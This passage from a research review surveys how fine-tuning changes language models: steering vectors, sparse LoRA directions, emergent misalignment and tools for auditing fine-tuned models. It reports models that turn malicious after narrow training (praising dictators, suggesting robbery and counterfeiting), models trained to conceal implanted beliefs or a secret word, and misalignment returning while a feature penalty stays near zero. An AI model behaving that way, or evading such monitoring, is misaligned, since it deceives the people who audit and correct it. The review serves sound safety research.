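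A fixed vector is more restrictive than a rank-1 adapter because its strength can't vary between tokens. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze four small models and trained one vector per layer using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems. Across two training sets and two test sets, the vectors matched or beat full fine-tuning in six of 16 comparisons and fell short by 1 to 7 percentage points in the other ten. A rank-4 adapter narrowed the shortfall in nine of those ten, which suggests that what the vectors miss depends on the token.

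Some of these gains probably do not come from better reasoning. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 0.63% on grade-school maths problems before training and 73.84% with the trained vectors. The reward required answers in a particular format, and a model that almost never scores at first may mostly be learning that format.

The follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), trained only one vector at one layer and left everything else unchanged. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the best layer raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 14.3 to about 40. Training vectors at every layer raised it to 42.9, and full fine-tuning raised it to 43.8, so a single direction produced close to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

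The last layer's vector raised the score to 29.4, mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, produced about three quarters of the same improvement. In Llama 3.1 8B, the word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. In these cases, the vector starts the model on a kind of answer that it could already produce. The vectors in the middle layers did better, and simple word substitution doesn't explain their effect.

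A small number of trained parameters can also make a change look more concentrated than it is. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters in Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, which raised the model's average on six maths benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1. Full fine-tuning reached 55.2. Each parameter scales a fixed rank-2 change in several matrices at once, so the 13 together can alter activations throughout the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and training only had to change its style, for example by making its answers longer.

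### When a fixed vector is not enough

Reinforcement learning seems to suit these tiny changes better than imitation does. On grade-school maths, Morris and colleagues trained just 13 numbers and raised accuracy from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning, but only to 83% with example solutions. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, trained one fixed vector per selected layer to make a base model imitate a fine-tuned one. The vectors recovered over 85% of the fine-tuned model's gain on most tasks when that model was trained by reinforcement learning, but did much worse when it was trained in other ways. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar contrast in image generators.

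The reason may be that reinforcement learning rewards answers the model already produces some of the time, so making them more likely can be enough. Imitation training uses example solutions from another model, which contain many details the model would not have written, and different tokens need different corrections. This fits the earlier finding that added directions recovered far more of the reasoning gap for models trained with reinforcement learning than for models trained to imitate.

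Fixed vectors also did poorly in the layers nearest the output. To find out why, Cai and colleagues kept a single direction but let its strength depend on the token:

$$h' = h + b\,\sigma(a \cdot h),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that limits the strength to between 0 and 1. This improved the results at all four late layers they tested. A version with as many trained numbers but a constant strength did not help in the same way. A late vector has few remaining layers that could turn a constant push into different effects on different tokens, so the variation has to be in the push itself. The backdoor vector could work despite being constant because it had many layers of attention after it.

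### How many directions each matrix needs

Ordinary adapters can use more than one direction. In *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) tested how many of these directions matter. They adapted three kinds of matrix in four late layers of two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama. They first trained a normal adapter for a while. Then they replaced the columns of $B$ with an equivalent set of directions at right angles to each other, froze those directions, and trained only how strongly the adapter used each one. They repeated this second stage with only the top two, four or eight directions in each matrix.

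Two or four directions gave the best accuracy in all twelve combinations of three benchmarks, two models and two random seeds. Some of these were ties, and for one model, two, four and eight directions had the same average accuracy on one benchmark. The differences are small: on grade-school maths, Qwen scored 55.5% with two directions, 54.9% with four and 53.5% with eight. With up to 256 test questions and two seeds, the standard error is about 2 points, so I would conclude only that two directions do about as well as eight.

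Two to four directions per matrix add up to 24 to 48 if we count all twelve matrices. When Sato and colleagues ranked the directions across the whole adapter, the top 32 did nearly as well on that benchmark (55.3%), but the top four reached only 44.1%. The adapter's effect is therefore concentrated in a few directions within each matrix but spread over many matrices.

A few of the directions had large effects by themselves. Removing one direction from a query matrix lowered Qwen's accuracy on the same benchmark by 14 points, whereas removing most of the Marcus Aurelius features changed almost nothing. The small space that the directions span seems stable, but results were mixed when the researchers rotated the set of directions, so the 14-point drop doesn't show that this direction is privileged.

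The size of a change was again a poor guide to its effect. Projecting Qwen's fully trained adapter onto the directions from the first stage kept 95.9% of its squared size but lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 53.1%. The model scored 32.4% before training, so discarding 4.1% of the adapter's squared size removed 28% of the accuracy gain.

Sato and colleagues also conclude that the important directions are in late layers, but they adapted only late layers, so they had no early ones to compare. Ward and colleagues provide better evidence because their adapter covered all 64 layers. Removing a component of that adapter changed the predictions most when the component was in the middle or late layers, especially layers 44–46 and 62.

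### Whether a sufficient vector is the one fine-tuning used

A vector that reproduces the fine-tuned behaviour may differ from the change that fine-tuning made. Suppose adding a vector $s$ to the activation raises an output by $g \cdot s$, where $g = (1, 1)$. The vectors $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ each raise the output by 2. If fine-tuning had added the first and a researcher trained the second, the researcher's vector would have the same effect on the output despite being at right angles to the real change.

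In practice, different vectors can produce similar behaviour. When Wang and colleagues retrained a vector for the same function from different random seeds, the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in succession, each constrained to be at right angles to the earlier ones at every layer. On a science benchmark, a small model scored 67.5% with the first set alone and 62.0% with the eighth alone. However, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports that replacement vectors at right angles to the originals did not match them at the two layers tested. That experiment allowed a vector at only one layer, which probably leaves fewer alternatives.

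*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a general argument for why tests of a model's output may not identify a unique steering vector. For small steps, adding a vector $v$ to the activation changes the logits by $Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If another vector $v_0$ has $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect on the output. However, $J$ changes from prompt to prompt, so a $v_0$ that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

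Their experiments are less persuasive than their argument. They added random directions at right angles to a steering vector and found little difference in five traits, but a random direction usually has little effect on anything. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods and found similar scores, even for a pair with a cosine of −0.54. Those two vectors point in largely opposite directions, so their sentiment scores were probably similar because neither vector changed the sentiment much.

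A vector extracted from an adapter is better evidence about the adapter than one trained from scratch, even if it reproduces the fine-tuned behaviour less well. Ablating the extracted direction in the fine-tuned model would test whether the behaviour depends on it.

All the adapters in these studies are also restricted, and unrestricted training may find a different solution. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on older models, including LLaMA2-7B. It examined the leading singular vectors of each weight matrix, the directions along which the matrix acts most strongly. LoRA often introduced leading directions unlike any in the original matrix, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning almost never did, even when both methods reached the same accuracy. The intruder dimensions mostly disappeared when LoRA's rank was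 very high, so the restriction seems to cause them. Weakening them restored some of the model's earlier abilities with little loss on the new task.

Wang and colleagues' results show that restricting the adapter to one layer can also change the model's behaviour. Models with adapters on a single layer could identify the hidden functions, while those with adapters on all layers almost completely failed, probably because they overfitted the training examples. The simple vector resulted from this restriction, and it accounts for a behaviour that the all-layer adapters barely produced.

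The Marcus Aurelius adapter would be a good candidate for the same kind of test. One could average its difference vectors at layer 16 or 22, add that average to the base model's activations, and measure whether "do not" becomes more likely than "don't". If it does, ablating features one at a time may have failed because a single direction was spread over many of them. Subtracting the same average from the fine-tuned activations would also show how much of the fivefold reconstruction gap comes from a constant shift.

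## Emergent misalignment: when a few readable features control the change

The best evidence that a few readable features can control a fine-tuned model comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code (recounted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect mostly disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code can't be the whole cause.

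The training data contained nothing about dictators, so something in the model must connect insecure code with general malice. A feature that represents a type of character is a plausible link. A malicious speaker is more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code and to praise dictators, so strengthening a feature for malicious characters would produce both behaviors.

### Ten features out of 2.1 million

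*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) looked for such features in GPT-4o. This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied out-of-context reasoning. They first reproduced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning the model on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance. A model fine-tuned only on bad advice about car maintenance, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

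The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o before OpenAI turned it into a chat model, so all of its features existed before the fine-tuning. They ran the chat model and its fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts likely to bring out bad behaviour, averaged each feature's strength over the tokens, and ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had raised that average. They then steered the chat model with each of the top 1,000 features. For the most promising ones, they adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

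Feature 10, which the researchers call the "toxic persona," was the most effective. In ordinary text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as two wartime servicemen joking about their attacks. It also activates strongly on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without ethics. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice and another for sarcastic remarks by fictional characters.

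Adding the toxic persona direction to GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The other nine features also caused misalignment when added and suppressed it when subtracted, to varying degrees. In the main set of models, the rise in feature 10 alone perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others.

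Each feature's number is its rank by activation change. The ten listed here range from 10 to 573, so the nine features that fine-tuning strengthened most aren't on the list. The ranking was useful for narrowing the search, since it placed the toxic persona feature tenth out of 2.1 million, but it took steering to identify which of the top features control misalignment.

No single feature fully explains emergent misalignment in these results. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not reduce its factual accuracy, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and no single feature reproduced any of those mixtures. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice activated a different combination of the ten features than fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice did.

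The feature can also become more active without the model becoming misaligned. When 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues reasonably see this as a possible early warning, but it also means that a readable increase in the right feature isn't enough to predict what the model will do.

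Subtracting a large multiple of a feature's direction can suppress misalignment even if fine-tuning's change to that feature didn't cause it. Resetting the ten features to their strengths before fine-tuning would test more directly where the change is stored, and would be the most comparable test to the ablations in the Marcus Aurelius adapter.

### A direction shared by several fine-tuned models

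Soligo, Turner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 without a dictionary. They found a direction in a misaligned model's activations by taking the difference between its average activations on bad answers and on good ones. According to Nadaf, directions found this way in models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing the layer-24 direction from every layer cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it from layer 24 alone cut the rate to 4%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

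This is about as concentrated as a change in activations can be, and the test involved ablating the direction rather than amplifying it. But the models all started from the same released checkpoint, so their agreement doesn't show that different base models share a direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds a direction from pairs of good and bad answers in much the same way and warns that the direction may also encode differences in content or style.

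The direction may be less general than these cosines suggest. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) attributes much of the agreement to similar training data, since the original datasets all consisted of bad answers to people seeking advice. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction reduced misalignment, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code increased it. A single direction might therefore control misalignment in each model, but not the same direction in every model.

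*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour after training on 13 datasets and found that one component accounted for 77.5% of the variation. This is also not good evidence that one feature controls the behaviours, because separate features could make them rise and fall together too.

The shared direction is also hard to find in the weights. Soligo and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter, and the vector it adds had a cosine of only 0.04 with the shared direction. Removing the shared direction from that vector reduced misalignment only from 17% to 13%. Later layers seem to convert what the adapter adds into something closer to the shared direction. Similarly, Nadaf subtracted a persona component from the weight changes of three finished adapters. The component made up 0.3% of the total change, and removing it did not reduce broad misalignment. A behaviour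 can therefore depend on a few directions in the activations even though those directions barely appear in the weight update that produces it.

### The same search in four open models

GPT-4o's weights and dictionary are private, but others have found similar features in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. They compared each model with a version fine-tuned on good advice in the same subject, which removes changes that come only from learning to discuss that subject.

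Vetter and colleagues found that between 7% and 27% of the features in their dictionaries changed in average strength, depending on the model and layer. A small fraction of the features accounted for most of the total shift. Even 7% is more than 9,000 features, though, because their smallest dictionaries have about 131,000. The features that shifted most are also not necessarily related to misalignment. The researchers read the descriptions of the 200 that rose most and the 200 that fell most, and found that most concerned things such as conversation structure or particular tokens.

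They picked 25 to 39 features per model whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, deception, sarcasm or safety, and steered the model with each one. The table gives the highest rate of misaligned answers from fine-tuning, and the highest rate from steering with one feature while at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Steering with one feature | Features that induced misalignment |
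|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% | 9 of 29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% | 7 of 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 24.6% | 4 of 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.7% | 16.3% | 5 of 25 |

The feature that produced the 62.1% result activates on attempts to jailbreak an assistant into an "evil" mode, much like the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. In both Gemma models, a single feature could cause more misalignment than the fine-tuning had.

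A feature's description helped predict how well it steered, but its rank by activation change did not. Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from the same 200 with the largest shifts. The best rate of coherent misalignment averaged 0.06% to 0.20% for the random features and 2.2% to 4.6% for those selected by description. So for this behaviour, a readable label is decent evidence that a feature has an effect. But four out of five selected features induced no misalignment, which kept their averages low.

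Strengthening any of a surprisingly wide range of features suppressed misalignment. In Llama, strengthening a feature linked to the model describing its role as an assistant cut misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut it from 27.5% to 1.3%. Emergent misalignment seems unlikely to consist of a lack of polite uncertainty. Steering a model strongly towards ordinary assistant behaviour can probably override whatever fine-tuning did, so suppressing misalignment with a feature is weaker evidence about its cause than inducing misalignment with one.

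The features that best induced misalignment were not always good at suppressing it. The top ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently restore good behaviour. Using Gemma 3's jailbreak feature to suppress misalignment reduced it from 35.0% to 5.4% after medical training, but only from 25.4% to 16.3% after legal training. The results would probably be more even if that feature accounted for the whole change in every model.

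The "data attribution" in the title is a search for text that activates these features. Vetter and colleagues scanned a million web documents. The strongest matches included stories about villains, accounts of domination and, for the sarcasm features, mocking commentary on many subjects. For each of 23 features, they then fine-tuned the models on the 1,000 best-matching documents. The targeted feature became stronger in 21 cases, and in eight it was among the 200 features that rose most. But the models mostly began to write like web pages instead of giving coherent, malicious answers.

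Cleaning up the documents and pairing them with prompts did little to increase misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, with 32% of answers incoherent. When a language model used the same documents as inspiration for new questions and answers, training on the results raised the rate to as much as 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Similar data based on random documents gave 4.0% in the same model at the same learning rate, so both the content and the form of the data matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that ordinary web text, even about villains, doesn't do this. That would explain why strengthening the persona feature isn't always enough to cause misalignment. Another possible explanation is that the documents strengthened the feature too little.

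### Blocking twenty features during training

Steering can show what a feature can do. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) prevented fine-tuning from using such features to test whether it needs them. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and a dictionary of about 131,000 features at layer 20 of 32. They compared the original model with one fine-tuned on bad financial advice and selected features in three stages.

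They began with the 250 features whose average strength on 44 test prompts had risen most and the 250 whose strength had fallen most. For each feature that had risen, they tested whether adding its direction to the original model caused misalignment and whether subtracting it from the fine-tuned model removed misalignment. For features that had fallen, they swapped the addition and subtraction. They kept about 40 features from each group and tried each at a range of strengths, with incoherence limited to 10%. They then chose the 20 that most reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned model, from among those that could also cause it in the original.

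They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty. Let $z_k$ be a feature's strength in the original model and $z'_k$ its strength in the model being trained, on the same token. If $K^+$ contains the selected features that had risen and $K^-$ those that had fallen, the penalty is the average over training tokens of

$$\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z'_k - z_k)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k - z'_k)^2.$$

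Training minimises the usual loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty. If a feature in $K^+$ has strength 2 in the original model, a strength of 5 adds $3^2 = 9$ to the penalty, while a strength of 1 adds nothing. Training can change every other feature, and move these 20 in the harmless direction, without penalty.

Without the penalty, 40% of the answers to held-out prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had found the 20 features using finance alone, but they then used the same features while training on six subjects. At one intermediate strength, misalignment fell by 93% on average, while incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the training task fell by about 4%.

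The blocked models still gave bad advice on the subject they had been trained on, as the training task required, but mostly behaved well elsewhere. This suggests that bad behaviour spreads from one subject to others through the 20 features, and that a model can learn the narrow task without them.

Penalising 20 random features had no effect on misalignment, but random features are a weak baseline. Most features in a large dictionary are rarely active on a given kind of text, and penalising a feature that training wouldn't have changed does nothing. A better comparison is the 20 features with the largest activation changes. Penalising those reduced misalignment only partially and did much worse than penalising the features screened by steering. Vetter and colleagues also found that the size of a feature's change was a poor guide to its effect.

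The penalty worked much less well when Ustaomeroglu and Qu shuffled which features they kept from rising and which from falling. Blocking only the rises or only the falls also worked less well than blocking both, so emergent misalignment involves losing some features as well as gaining others.

Misalignment depended on a small number of features, but more than one or two. Blocking more features reduced it further, with a sharp drop at around 13. The three features added between 10 and 13 had only a weak effect when blocked alone, so they don't explain the drop by themselves. A likely explanation is that the features can partly substitute for one another, and blocking ten leaves enough of them to sustain the misalignment. Blocking features one at a time could then make each look unimportant.

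### How misalignment came back

The 93% reduction came after one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned even with strong penalties. One model trained on the data twice gave misaligned answers to 32% of the held-out prompts, although the penalty it incurred stayed near zero throughout training.

They considered whether the dictionary had stopped fitting the model, so that the 20 features no longer had their original meanings. This seems unlikely to be the main cause, because the dictionary still reconstructed the layer-20 activations well. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each feature keeps its meaning, but a large change in the model's features would probably have increased the reconstruction error.

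Another possibility was that the layers after layer 20, which the penalty doesn't directly affect, had learned to produce misalignment by themselves. To test this, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers and trained only the earlier ones. Misalignment still returned, so its return doesn't require changes in the later layers.

They then replaced the model's layer-20 activation with the original model's at every token it generated. The later layers kept their fine-tuned weights, but misalignment fell from 32% to 0%, with no incoherent answers and only 2% refusals. This is strong evidence that the signal for misalignment was already present at layer 20. But because the replacement changed the whole activation, we can't tell whether that signal came from a few other features, thousands of small shifts, or a change in the reconstruction error.

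They repeated the three-stage search on the model in which misalignment had returned and found 20 new features at the same layer that could still induce and repair misalignment. Each feature's score is the percentage points of misalignment it adds to the original model plus the points it removes from the misaligned one. The score averaged 14 for the new features and 24 for the original 20. Blocking a combined set of 100 features from both searches kept misalignment lower throughout longer training.

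Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that training had found other features with the same effect, at or before the blocked layer. This is the best explanation of their results, but the near-zero penalty supports it less than it appears to. They computed the penalty only on the answers in the fine-tuning data, so the original 20 features could have stayed largely inactive on financial advice and still become more active on the test prompts, where the penalty did not apply.

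### Why other features can take over

A small example shows how a few features can dominate a change without being the only ones capable of carrying it. Suppose training rewards a quantity

$$y = a + 0.2\,(b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_{10}),$$

where $a$ is the strength of a persona feature and the $b_i$ are the strengths of ten weaker alternatives. All of them start at zero. Gradient-based training raises each strength in proportion to its coefficient, so after time $t$ the persona feature has strength $t$ and each alternative has strength $0.2t$. The persona feature contributes $t$ to $y$, and the alternatives together contribute $10 \times 0.2 \times 0.2t = 0.4t$. The persona feature therefore carries $1/1.4 \approx 71\%$ of the change.

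If a penalty holds $a$ at zero, the alternatives still grow at the same rate, and $y$ reaches its old level after 3.5 times as much training. Removing the persona feature would take away 71% of the effect in the model trained without the penalty and none of it in the model trained with it. In the BLOCK-EM results, blocking the main features likewise works well at first, then fails as training strengthens the alternatives.

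Real training doesn't reward misalignment directly, so there must also be a reason why it keeps moving the model towards a broad solution after the model has learned the narrow task. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises an argument by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment is a more stable solution, with a lower loss, than bad behaviour confined to one subject. If so, longer training would keep pushing the model towards general misalignment by any route still available.

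Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5 14B also distinguish the features that training tends to use from those a finished model depends on. Nadaf had the original model read the same answers under two sets of instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and extracted a small set of directions from the difference in activations. Nadaf fixed these directions before fine-tuning any model. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%.

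But when Nadaf removed the same directions from a model that had already become misaligned, only about 36% of the misalignment went away. The directions seem necessary for the behaviour to form in this setting, but the finished model may also express it in other ways. Alternatively, removing them at that stage may just be less effective. Nadaf reports that misalignment did not return in a second pass through the data, unlike in BLOCK-EM. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play any bad character.

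Possible substitution may limit the use of these features as a warning. The toxic persona feature separated misaligned from aligned versions of GPT-4o without error, but nobody had trained those models to keep its activation low. Once a developer includes such features in the training objective, low activations on the training data are weak evidence of alignment, since a model can satisfy the penalty almost perfectly and still give misaligned answers to a third of the test prompts.

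## Ways to explain a fine-tuned model without relying on single features

A complete record of the weight change explains a fine-tuned model in one sense, because it reproduces the new behaviour on every prompt, but nobody could read it and predict what the model will write. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) makes a similar point about the full trace of a network's computation, which is causal and accurate but treats every input separately, so it doesn't help with new inputs.

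A useful explanation must be short enough that someone can use it to predict the model's behaviour on new prompts. Changing the parts of the model it describes should also change the behaviour in the predicted way. Because a short description of a large change will be incomplete, the explanation should include an estimate of how much it omits.

The tests of single features showed that good predictions aren't evidence of a cause. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that interventions have limits too. If editing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses, the edit works on the prompts tested, but other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and the edit may fail on a new jailbreak.

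*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a completeness test for what an explanation leaves out. The test replaces every internal variable outside the explanation with a baseline value and checks whether the behaviour remains. If the baseline is the base model's value on the same token, the test measures the recovery ratio $R(S)$ from earlier, and the explanation omits $1 - R(S)$ of the behaviour. An explanation can pass on average and still miss a pathway that only unusual prompts activate, such as a backdoor. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a stricter standard, faithfulness, which requires the steps of the explanation to match the model's activations at each layer. "The model avoids contractions" can predict the behaviour perfectly and still fail that standard, because it has no steps to compare with the activations.

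### Groups of features that are active together

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) grouped features and tested each group as a unit. They ran short prompts, such as a few solved examples followed by "The capital city of China is", through Gemma 2 2B and kept the five most active features at each token in each layer. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. After discarding features active on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected set as a group. The number of groups therefore depends on the data, whereas it was fixed in advance for the clustering of the Marcus Aurelius features.

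The intervention swaps one component for another. Setting the China component to zero and amplifying the Nigeria component made the model give Abuja as the capital of China. Swapping the "capital" component for the "language" component made it answer "Chinese", and swapping both pairs made it answer "English". The table gives the share of swaps that produced the intended answer.

| Task | Swap the concept | Swap the relation | Swap both |
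|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts, whole components | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Country facts, one feature from each component | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the model represents concepts across populations of features. They may be right, but a single feature already succeeds 83% of the time, so knowledge about countries doesn't look very spread out. The comparison also favours the components, because a single feature edits only one layer, while the China component edits nearly all of them. The China features in successive layers may be much the same direction, passed from one layer to the next. A fairer test would compare the whole component with one feature per layer.

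The correlation rule suits concepts tied to one word. If two features are both active on "China" and nowhere else in the prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, whatever else they represent. A style that affects many tokens to different degrees would be harder to isolate this way.

The components were extracted automatically, but the researchers chose by hand which ones stood for which concept, using different rules for different tasks. Automated feature labels helped little, as none of the components from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain. Some components were also not very specific. Ablating those for verbs lowered accuracy on country facts from 100% to 73%.

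All of this work studies a single model rather than comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. To adapt the method, one could run both models on the same text, link features whose changes in strength are correlated, and reset the features in each resulting component to their base-model strengths. The share of the behaviour that disappears would measure how much that component contributes to the change.

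### Reading the average difference

Another approach skips the dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. (Minder and Dumas also led the work on false crosscoder features.) At a middle layer, they averaged the difference vector separately for each of the first five token positions:

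$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \left(h'_j(x) - h_j(x)\right).$$

Averaging the difference vectors across passages cancels most of what depends on the passage and keeps whatever fine-tuning adds every time. Chopra removed that constant part before decomposing the difference vectors.

The Activation Difference Lens interprets these average activation differences with the logit lens and Patchscope, and also uses them to steer the fine-tuned model while it responds to ordinary requests. Patchscope inserts a vector into a token-repetition prompt and records which token the model outputs. One of the models had learned to like cats from training on lists of numbers. When it was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began by offering "a cozy cat coffee".

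To test whether this helps an auditor, the researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts, and others showed emergent misalignment or had been trained to hide a secret word. A grader with access to the true objective scored each answer from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Broad objective (score of 2 or more) | Specific details (score of 4 or more) |
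|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to the models | 39% | 1% |

The agent was more than twice as good at naming the broad objective. The paper also reports that it was over 30 times better on specifics, but that ratio is imprecise because its denominator is about 1%, or one or two successes in 165 runs (five for each of 33 models).

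The average difference also passed a test by intervention. Minder and colleagues took three small models that had learned false facts and reset their activations to the base model's value along $\bar\delta$ alone:

$$\tilde h = h' - \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert^2}\,(h' - h).$$

All three models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, while resetting random activation differences had almost no effect on two of them and a much smaller effect on the third. Two of the models also predicted ordinary web text better. The researchers interpret this as overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its loss by always giving cake-related words a higher probability, which makes its predictions worse on other subjects. The researchers report the change in loss but not the share of fine-tuning's total improvement that disappeared,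 so we don't know how much of what the models learned lies outside this one direction.

More varied training data weakened the trace, as we would expect if overfitting is the cause. Adding one web document for every ten fine-tuning documents made the trace much weaker, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the objective. The models still learned the false facts to some extent, but mixing also weakened that learning, most noticeably in Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. These 33 models may therefore be easy to read only because their training was narrow. The Marcus Aurelius adapter was also trained narrowly, so it is a promising case for the method, but we could infer little from success there about a general-purpose assistant.

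Mixing in other data during fine-tuning may hide the change from the Activation Difference Lens without removing it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models' outputs instead of their activations. At each position in unrelated text, it listed the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning had raised most, then found the tokens that appeared on the most lists. This outperformed the Activation Difference Lens at every mixing ratio tested. A variant that groups tokens by where they appear together also separated cakes from code comments in a model trained on both, with some overlap.

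They also tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had then been trained to conceal them. The most frequent tokens were related to at least a third of these beliefs, but a token usually identifies only a belief's subject. For example, "Kotlin" indicates a belief about that programming language, but not that reward models supposedly penalise its nullable types. Some matches, such as "Tech" and "math", are so general that they might also fit a different list of 52 beliefs made up for comparison. Counting the matches with such a list would show how many to expect by chance.

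A list of tokens also doesn't show how much it misses. Natural language autoencoders could provide an estimate. One network describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The share of variance the second network recovers measures how much information the description preserves. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to three models with emergent misalignment. An agent using the descriptions scored 2.67 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.55 for the Activation Difference Lens and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. The descriptions tended to open with the genre of the text and mention the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing.

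The measure of missing information needs some adjustment before we can use it to study fine-tuning. Blasi Núñez and colleagues report the variance recovered for whole activations, but a description could preserve most of an activation and still miss the small part that fine-tuning changed. The method also rescales every vector to the same length, so it would give the same description for a small change and a large one in the same direction.

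### Training a model to report what it learned

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to describe their own fine-tuning. They started with hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each fine-tuned on a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained one further LoRA adapter across all of them. If $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ the frozen adapter for behaviour $i$, and $b_i$ a description of that behaviour, the shared adapter $A$ minimises

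$$-\sum_i \log p_{M + \Delta_i + A}(b_i \mid x),$$

where $x$ is a general question such as whether the model has any unusual habits. Because $A$ and the questions are the same for every model, the only way to produce different answers is to make use of something that $\Delta_i$ changed.

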